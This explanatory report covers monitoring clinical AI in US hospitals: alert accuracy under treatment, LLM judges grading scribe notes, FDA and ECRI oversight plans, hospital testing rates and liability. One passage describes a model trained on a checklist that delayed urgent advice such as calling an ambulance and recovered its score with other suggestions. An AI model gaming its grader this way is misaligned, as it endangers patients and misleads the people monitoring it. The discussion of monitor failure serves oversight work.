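A fall in the measured share of correct alerts can mean that the alerts are working. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Staff respond, and treatment prevents 20 of the 40 deteriorations. The records show only 20 deteriorations among the flagged patients, so the measured positive predictive value is 20% instead of 40%. Measured sensitivity falls too. If another 10 patients deteriorate without an alert, the model flagged 40 of the 50 patients at risk, or 80%. Sensitivity calculated from the records is only 20 of 30, or 67%.

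The obvious reactions to this apparent decline would do harm. If the hospital turned the alerts off, the 20 patients would no longer be saved, and the score, still running in the background, would look accurate again. If the vendor retrained the model on the new records, the model would learn that patients like these 20 were at low risk, the same mistake the pneumonia models made about asthma.

The bias can also make alerts look more accurate than they are. If an alert prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, those orders can turn a doubtful case into a recorded case of sepsis under the Sepsis-3 definition, and the alert then counts as correct.

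The most direct remedy, but also the hardest to justify, is to hide the alerts for a random tenth of flagged patients and measure accuracy in that group. In the example, the alerts save one flagged patient in five. To detect a five-point fall in accuracy, the hospital would have to hide 640 alerts, and about 128 patients whom staff could have saved would deteriorate. With 200 flagged patients a month, the test would take 32 months. The hospital could limit the harm by hiding only alerts just above the threshold, where the benefit is more doubtful, but it would learn little about the patients with the highest scores.

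Another option is to count urgent treatment as a bad outcome, so that an alert is correct if the patient either deteriorated or received the treatment. This is easy to do, and it includes the 20 saved patients. But suppose staff also treated 30 of the 60 patients who would have stayed well anyway. The measured positive predictive value would then be 70% instead of the true 40%, and further unnecessary treatment would raise it more.

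Statisticians can try to estimate what would have happened without treatment by comparing treated patients with similar untreated ones. This works only if the records contain everything that led staff to treat one patient and not another, but a nurse's sense that someone looks unwell is often missing from them.

Doctors can instead review a random sample of flagged patients and judge whether each alert was reasonable given what was known at the time. Reviewers should not see what happened to the patient afterwards. No patient goes without care, but reviewing 50 records a month at ten minutes each takes more than eight hours, and the doctors' judgement is less objective than an outcome. Review is probably still the best choice for most hospitals, because the other methods either put patients at risk or depend on assumptions that the hospital can't check.

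### Monitoring tools that write

Clinicians can read only a tiny share of the notes that AI scribes write. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) reports that one vendor's system drafts notes for more than a million encounters a week. Developers therefore use a second model, called a judge, to grade the notes against written criteria.

Judges are good at spotting statements that don't belong in a note but poor at spotting omissions. In an experiment that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, eight judge designs did little better than chance at telling a complete note from the same note with one fact removed, such as an instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. Telling the judges to check for completeness did not fix the problem. Making them check every fact in the transcript against the note helped, but only partly.

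The wording of the judge's instructions can also greatly change the result. In an audit of three commercial scribes, the judge confirmed 9.3% of suspected errors under one wording and 79.0% under another. A hospital comparing two vendors' error rates needs to know that both used the same judge with the same instructions.

A judge can agree with clinicians on most notes and still miss the unsafe ones. Suppose 5 of 100 notes are unsafe. A judge that passes all five and wrongly rejects five safe notes still agrees with the clinicians on 90. Something similar happened in a test of a decision-support system for children's medicine, where judges told to pass or fail each answer passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

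Clinicians therefore have to read some of the notes that the judge passed. Suppose the judge flags 500 of 10,000 notes, and clinicians find real errors in 400 of those 500. They also read 300 random notes from the 9,500 that passed and find errors in three, or 1%. That suggests about 95 missed errors, so the judge caught roughly 400 of 495, a sensitivity of 81%. Because the sample contained only three errors, the judge could plausibly have missed anywhere from 20 to 275, and its sensitivity could be anywhere from 59% to 95%. The reviewers shouldn't know the judge's verdict, because people tend to go along with it. In a mammography study, wrong suggestions from an AI roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists.

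A change in the judge can look like a change in the scribe. Suppose 10% of a scribe's notes contain an error, and the judge catches 90% of those with no false alarms. It then passes 91% of all notes. If an update cuts the judge's catch rate to 60%, it passes 94%, and the scribe appears to have improved even though its error rate is still 10%.

Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend having the judge regularly grade a fixed set of notes that clinicians have already graded. Because the notes stay the same, any change in the grades beyond the judge's normal variation must come from the judge. In the example, the judge would catch about 60 of 100 faulty notes, down from about 90. The hospital can check the scribe similarly by rerunning it on a fixed set of recorded consultations and having clinicians compare the new notes with the old ones.

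| What has changed | Judge's grades on the old notes | Scribe's notes on the old recordings |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | Different | About the same |
| The scribe | About the same | Different |
| The patients or the way clinicians talk | About the same | About the same |

Of these checks, only clinicians' review of fresh notes can reveal the change in the last row. Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest using a CUSUM chart to track how often clinicians disagree with the judge, so that small increases accumulate until they trigger an alarm.

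A judge becomes less useful as a monitor if developers also use it to improve the scribe. When they keep whichever prompt earns the highest grades, they favour prompts whose errors the judge misses. In one study of medical consultations, a model trained to score points on a checklist could delay the decisive advice, such as calling an ambulance, and recover the lost points by adding other suggestions. The final test of a new version therefore needs clinicians and cases that were not used to select it.

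Using several judges may not solve these problems. The FDA is paying Cognita Imaging $1.29 million to develop a "jury" of language models for grading AI-written radiology reports, using one million exams (Pennic, 2026, *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation*). In the children's medicine test, though, panels agreed with physicians no more closely than the best single judge did. The judges also agreed with one another more than with the physicians, so a unanimous jury may simply share the same error.

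### Who may switch the tool off

A good chart helps only if someone has the authority to act on it. Marcus Schabacker, who runs ECRI, a nonprofit that investigates the safety of medical devices, told a conference in November 2026 that hospitals should decide who has that authority before they introduce a tool. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) adds that overriding a single output, suspending the tool across a unit and bringing it back may need different people. A nurse can ignore one alert at night, but someone on call must also be able to suspend a faulty tool, because a committee that meets monthly can't act in time. The hospital should rehearse the suspension.

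Suspending an AI tool can also harm patients. In the example where treatment saves 20 of every 100 flagged patients, a one-month suspension of a tool that flags 200 patients a month would leave 40 people to deteriorate. The hospital therefore needs a fallback, such as more frequent checks by nurses, and should confirm that it works before it is needed. Abou Mrad and colleagues warn that switching off a judge that blocks unsafe notes may also remove a safeguard.

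Schabacker also doubts that requiring a clinician to look at each result gives much protection. A radiologist may only glance at an X-ray that the software has already read, and the hospital won't know how many errors this catches unless it checks. It could test this by mixing cases with known errors into a training session, although people may look harder when they know they are in training.

### Adverse-event reports and recalls

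National reporting systems are meant to collect reports of rare failures from many hospitals. Manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions involving their devices, and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. These reports are most useful when the fault is visible, as when an infusion pump stops.

Many failures of clinical AI are visible only across many patients. Suppose a fracture detector normally misses 13 of every 100 fractures but misses 25 after a change of scanner. The 12 extra misses look like the 13 expected ones, so nobody has an obvious reason to file a report. The reports also don't record how often hospitals used a tool, even though ten reports are much less worrying for software that reads a million scans a year than for software that reads a thousand.

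An ECRI survey of 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance, suggests that many AI errors go unrecognised. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The sample is small and may not be typical, so these figures can't be taken as rates for American hospitals. The 35% is still striking, because noticing such errors is part of these people's job. Respondents most often encountered ambient scribes, which device reporting mostly doesn't cover.

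In August 2026, ECRI opened its own reporting network to reports of AI errors, including near misses and errors involving tools that are not medical devices. Its staff investigate each report, tell the sender what they found, and alert manufacturers and regulators to hazards. Schabacker said in November that reports had begun to arrive. Because reporting is voluntary, the network can reveal new kinds of failure but not how common they are.

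Recalls come later still, after someone has traced a fault to the product. For software, a recall often means a correction rather than a removal. The United States recorded more than 1,100 medical device recalls in 2025, 145 of them in the most serious class, according to the Chinese-language news report *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效* (康, 2026). Those totals cover every kind of device, so they can't show whether AI tools are more or less prone to recall. Even a separate count for AI would be hard to interpret, because a tool with no recalls may be safe or may have errors that nobody has measured.

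### The FDA's plans for national monitoring

The FDA has begun looking for a more active method. On 30 September 2025 it asked the public how to measure AI devices' performance in real use, and took comments until 1 December, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input On Real-World Performance Of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA acknowledges that companies test many devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are "not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". It asked hospitals and companies which measures and data they use, how they combine automated monitoring with expert review, what prompts a closer look, and how they respond when performance falls.

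The agency asking these basic questions had already authorised well over a thousand AI devices. The document proposed no rules and stated that it was not guidance. In its reply, the American College of Radiology stressed that hospitals should test tools locally before accepting them. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency plans to finalise its guidance on AI devices over the coming year and to draft advice on generative ones. Maryland Today's *New UMD FDA Collaboration to Advance Evaluation of AI Enabled Medical Devices* describes a joint research project with the FDA on drift and related problems, and says that no standard tools or datasets yet exist for monitoring AI after deployment.

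In November 2026, Schabacker announced that the FDA had given ECRI a contract to work on this, and ECRI (2026) issued a formal statement on 3 December. ECRI will recruit American hospitals to a Clinical AI Advisory Group, collect 12 months of data on devices in use, test some in its own laboratories, and publish the results on a public website. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) describes the project as a nationwide system that will monitor performance "in real time". Schabacker described it more modestly, as a framework that hospitals would help build for evaluating devices. He named no participating hospitals and gave no timetable or contract value. Recruitment runs until March 2027, so if the year of data collection begins after that, complete results can't appear before spring 2028.

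Pooling data would solve some of the problems a single hospital faces. Fifty hospitals with 200 alerts each a month would together produce 640 alerts in about two days, enough to detect a bad update that affected all of them. But outcomes would still take time to arrive, and treatment would still obscure part of the model's accuracy. Pooling can also hide a local fault. If the share of correct alerts fell from 30% to 15% at one of the 50 hospitals, the combined figure would fall only to 29.7%.

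*Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues, 2025) simulated this problem with four sites that used the same model to predict how breast cancers would respond to chemotherapy, and added artificial drift to the model's outputs. A detector that pooled all the sites caught 55% of the batches with drift, while separate detectors, each using its own site's past data, caught 86%. The separate detectors also raised false alarms on about 14% of the batches without drift, compared with 7% for the pooled detector. The simulation was small and its drift was artificial, but the same arithmetic applies to any pooled system. ECRI's website would be much more useful to a hospital if it showed each site's results separately, though hospitals may be reluctant to join if the public can see which of them has the worst figures.

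## Who has the means and the duty to check?

Most of the checks described so far need a hospital's own records and someone with the time to analyse them. Since 2023, the American Hospital Association (AHA) has asked hospitals in its yearly information technology survey whether they use predictive models and whether they test them. Paige Nong and colleagues analysed the 2023 answers, and *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports that slightly under half of the hospitals using predictive AI that year consistently evaluated it on their own patients.

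### How many hospitals test their models

By 2025, 81% of American hospitals used AI of some kind, as Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*. Generative tools (77% of hospitals) had overtaken predictive ones (69%). The most common use was AI scribes, in 73% of hospitals, and 55% used AI to help interpret images.

Richwine and colleagues describe the generative AI figure as more than double the 2024 rate, which slightly overstates the growth. The 2024 rate, 31.5%, covered only tools built into the health record. The comparable rate for 2025 is 61%, so use of these tools nearly doubled in a year.

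The 2024 survey also asked hospitals what share of their predictive models they had evaluated on their own data. Everson and colleagues analysed the answers, as did Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*. Among hospitals that use such models, the table gives the percentage that ran each check on most or all of them.

| Check | 2023 (Huang and colleagues) | 2024 (Huang and colleagues) | 2024 (Everson and colleagues) |
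|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.6% | 70.7% | 65.6% |
| Bias | 45% | 56.9% | 52.9% |
| Monitoring after introduction | Not given | 58.1% | 53.3% |

The last two columns come from the same survey, but the teams selected hospitals differently and may have treated missing answers differently. A gap of four or five points therefore isn't alarming. The rise from 2023 to 2024 is easier to trust because one team calculated both figures.

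Everson and colleagues found that 47% of these hospitals ran all three checks on most or all of their models, and 33% ran none of them that widely. Since about 76% of all hospitals used predictive models, roughly a quarter of American hospitals (0.76 × 0.33) were using such models without any routine check. Some of these hospitals may have tested a few models, but 28% of the group had already added a generative tool to their health records.

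The true rates are probably lower. Only 51.5% of hospitals answered in 2024 and 55% in 2025, and Huang and colleagues found that those that didn't answer were more often small, rural and independent. Both teams gave more weight to the answers of hospitals like the missing ones, but this can't correct for unmeasured differences, such as how much a hospital cares about AI. For example, if 66% of the model users that answered test for accuracy but only 40% of the others do, the national figure would be about 53%.

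The answers are also hard to interpret. "Evaluated for accuracy" could mean a replay of old records followed by a silent trial, or one AUROC that the vendor calculated on the hospital's data. The chief information officer typically answers for the hospital and may not know which was done. In 2024, 16.8% of hospitals were unsure who had developed their models, up from 1.0% a year earlier. Those hospitals can't have asked the developers how they tested the models. The testing questions covered only predictive models, so the answers don't show how many hospitals check the notes that AI scribes write.

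### Large systems and small hospitals

The next table combines Huang and colleagues' figures for predictive models with Everson and colleagues' figures for generative tools built into the health record.

| Type of hospital | Predictive models, 2023–24 | Generative tools, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 beds or more | 94.4% | 42.4% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65.0% | 26.8% |
| Part of a health system | 87.9% | 38.5% |
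| Independent | 40.1% | 16.3% |
| Urban | 83.8% | 35.5% |
| Rural | 61.3% | 25.4% |

Whether a hospital uses AI depends more on belonging to a health system than on location. When Huang and colleagues compared otherwise similar hospitals, system membership raised the chance of using predictive models by 27 percentage points, large size by 15, and a metropolitan location by only 4. *Hospital market concentration and hospital adoption of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (Chen and Yan, 2026) found a similar pattern in the 2025 survey. System membership was associated with greater use under every measure, while the difference between rural and urban hospitals appeared only under some definitions.

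These gaps are in the use of models, and hospitals that don't use models have none to test. But the 2023 data also showed that, among hospitals with models, independent hospitals evaluated theirs less often than hospitals in systems did.

Small hospitals may be adopting AI in the wrong order. In 2025, critical access hospitals, which are very small and mostly rural, were 8 percentage points less likely than otherwise similar hospitals to use predictive AI, but no less likely to use generative AI. Some are therefore starting with generative tools, whose errors are hardest to count, without having practiced by testing a risk score. They may also have more vendors to question. Among hospitals with generative tools, 85% used some from companies other than their records vendor, compared with 68% for predictive models.

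### What a check costs

Chen and Yan note that the survey data don't measure the resources hospitals put into AI, so the national figures can't show what a check costs. For a rough estimate, suppose a hospital monitors its sepsis score with the monthly review of 50 flagged patients described earlier, which takes doctors 100 hours a year. An analyst who spends four hours a month on the logs and control charts adds about 50 hours. Assuming an hour of staff time costs $100 on average, the hospital spends about $15,000 a year on one tool. The first year costs more because of the replay and the silent trial. If those take another 200 hours, the first-year total is about $35,000.

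The cost hardly depends on how many patients the hospital has. A cost of $15,000 works out to $1.50 per admission at a hospital with 10,000 admissions a year, and $10 at one with 1,500. The smaller hospital also learns less for its money, because it has fewer cases.

Most hospitals have more than one tool. Those with any AI reported about nine uses each in 2025, out of 16 on the survey's list. Checking nine tools at 150 hours each would take 1,350 hours, about two-thirds of a full-time job. The real figure should be lower, because checking scheduling and billing software doesn't require doctors to review patients' records. A large hospital system can hire someone for this and share the work among its hospitals. In a small independent hospital, the work probably falls to a doctor or nurse who would otherwise be seeing patients.

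### Who should answer for the tools?

Hospitals' comments to the FDA show that they would rather not carry this cost. In October 2026, provider groups argued that developers should be responsible for generative devices because developers are best placed to evaluate them. In December 2025, the AHA had asked the FDA to focus its monitoring on higher-risk devices and to address the shortages of staff and infrastructure that make monitoring difficult, according to the trade magazine 24x7. Device makers disagree about how much monitoring there should be. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that AdvaMed wants the FDA to avoid monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

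The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest American doctors' group, wants to divide responsibility among physicians, developers and healthcare organisations. In an issue brief described by Vaidya (2026) in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, the AMA gives each group distinct duties and argues that physicians can't be expected to protect patients from AI harm when so much of the technology is outside their control. In November it called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. It also wants AI companies to carry enough liability insurance and to disclose their products' limits and performance data. If an organisation requires the use of a tool, the AMA would hold that organisation or the vendor responsible for harmful errors.

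The AMA is right that doctors are a weak safeguard. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians' accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points when they saw a biased model's predictions. The AMA gives the example of a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results. The doctor may be unable to verify what the software received, and even a careful doctor can't tell that results are missing if the screen doesn't show it.

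The proposed protection for doctors who use a tool "as intended" has a weakness, because the vendor writes the statement of intended use. If that statement requires clinicians to verify every output independently, a doctor who relied on a wrong output did not use the tool as intended and would lose the protection. A law would have to set out what a doctor can reasonably verify in the time available. But if the protection were too broad, doctors would have less reason to question an output that looked wrong.

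The providers' argument is only partly right. The developer can test updates and repair the model, but the hospital has the patients' outcomes and can switch the tool off. Neither should be solely responsible, because each lacks information the other has. A workable split would have the developer define what the tool predicts, test each update and announce it, while the hospital keeps the logs, measures the results and reports faults. With HTI-5 removing the federal requirement for model cards, hospitals would have to write most of the developer's duties into their contracts.

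American hospitals have little specific legal duty to do their share of the checking. They have to ask about inputs such as race or sex, but no general federal rule requires them to measure a tool's accuracy on their own patients. For most hospitals, the main legal pressure is the risk of a lawsuit.

### Who pays when a tool harms a patient

An injured patient can sue the doctor, the hospital or the vendor, but has to prove something different against each. A doctor is negligent if the care was worse than a reasonable doctor would have provided. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) points out that AI may change what counts as reasonable. A doctor could then face a claim for following a wrong alert or for ignoring a correct one. A hospital is liable for its employees' negligence and sometimes for its own, such as introducing a tool without adequate testing. A vendor can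 be liable for a defective product or an inadequate warning, although courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. Federal law blocks most state lawsuits over the design of devices that went through premarket approval. It generally does not block lawsuits over devices cleared through the 510(k) route, which nearly all AI devices take.

The patient must also show that the fault caused the injury, which is especially hard when a tool's performance has declined. The fracture detector described earlier normally misses 13 fractures in every 100, but misses 25 after a change of scanner. If a patient whose fracture it missed after the change sues the hospital for failing to retest it, the patient must show that the detector would otherwise have found the fracture. The detector would have missed 13 of those 25 fractures anyway, so the chance that the change harmed this patient is 12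 in 25, or 48%. Civil courts usually require more than 50%, so on these figures alone, none of the 12 patients harmed by the hospital's neglect could prove it. A log of versions and inputs might help to identify them, but the hospital decides whether to keep one.

Few decided cases show how courts will treat clinical AI. Bettelheim describes a wrongful death suit in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer was not liable because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. This is a single ruling from one state, and it depended on the wording of one licence. In the same article, Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, says that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. That may be true of AI in general, but the article's only medical case went the other way. The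 Texas settlement with Pieces Technologies is little help as a precedent because it concerned advertising, not an injured patient.

Vendors have a strong incentive to put similar wording in their contracts. They can also use an indemnification clause, in which one side promises to cover the other's losses from lawsuits. Suppose a court awards a patient $2 million and puts 60% of the fault on the vendor. The vendor owes $1.2 million and the hospital $800,000. If the hospital has agreed to indemnify the vendor, it must repay the $1.2 million and so bears the whole award. A contract can also cap the vendor's liability. If the cap is one year's fees, say $100,000, the hospital can't recover more from the vendor even if the software caused the entire loss. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such terms, but a small hospital can't count on that.

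Vendors' indemnification clauses reduce their reason to look for faults and leave the cost with a customer that may be unable to find them. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA's framework targets these clauses. Changing them would probably do more for safety than protecting doctors, because it would return some of the cost of a faulty model to the company that can repair it. Compulsory insurance could help in a similar way, because an insurer that expected to pay for a vendor's errors would want to see test results before setting the premium. However, the insurer would have no obvious reason to show those results to hospitals.

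Fear of lawsuits can also discourage testing. If a hospital tests its fracture detector, finds that it misses a quarter of fractures and keeps using it, a patient's lawyer will want the test report. A hospital that never tested has no such report to hand over, although a court might find that failing to test was negligent too. American law eases this problem by letting hospitals send some safety reports in confidence to approved organisations. This generally keeps the reports out of court, but also keeps them from patients and from other hospitals considering the same tool.

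### Sharing the work

Chen and Yan suggest evaluating shared technical expertise for hospitals with few resources, including help with testing and monitoring. Several arrangements could provide this expertise, and they differ in who would learn the results and who could act on them.

| Arrangement | Who would see the results | Who could act on them |
|---|---|---|
| Regional testing service | The member hospitals | Each member, by changing the threshold or stopping the tool |
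| Pooled registry | The operator, and others if its rules allow | The FDA, for devices; hospitals that see their own figures |
| Audit paid for by the vendor | The vendor first | The vendor, by repairing the model for all its customers |

A regional service would suit small hospitals best. Suppose 20 hospitals, each with 1,500 admissions a year, hire one team. Together they have 30,000 admissions a year, about 2,100 of which involve sepsis. A group that makes up a tenth of patients would have 100 sepsis cases in about six months, compared with more than nine years at one of these hospitals alone. The team could write its software once and reuse it at every site, but it would still have to check each hospital's threshold separately. Twenty hospitals that threatened to drop a tool together would also get more attention from a vendor than one would. About 70% of hospitals belong to health systems,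 which already work somewhat like this, so the service would mainly be for the rest.

Registries collect more data, but a registry's operator may notice that a tool is failing at one hospital and have no authority to suspend it. The FDA can act, but only if the tool is a medical device. A registry therefore needs a rule that it will warn the affected hospital promptly, as well as publish averages later. ECRI's project for the FDA could test whether hospitals will supply data under that rule.

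When a vendor pays for an audit, the results go straight to the company that can correct the model everywhere. But the auditor depends on the vendor as its client. The vendor may also be the only one to receive the results, in which case a hospital could keep using a version the vendor already knows is faulty. A contract can reduce this second risk by requiring the auditor to send the full report to the vendor and its customers on the same day.

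Public money could pay for any of these. Its main advantage is that a government can require publication as a condition of the grant, which a hospital buying a single product can rarely do. About 31% of the 4,376 general hospitals in the AHA's 2024 data, or nearly 1,400, are independent. At the assumed $15,000 a year, monitoring one tool in each would cost about $20 million annually, less than a fifth of what the government expects HTI-5 to save each year. But each hospital would still need someone who reads the results and has the authority to switch the tool off.
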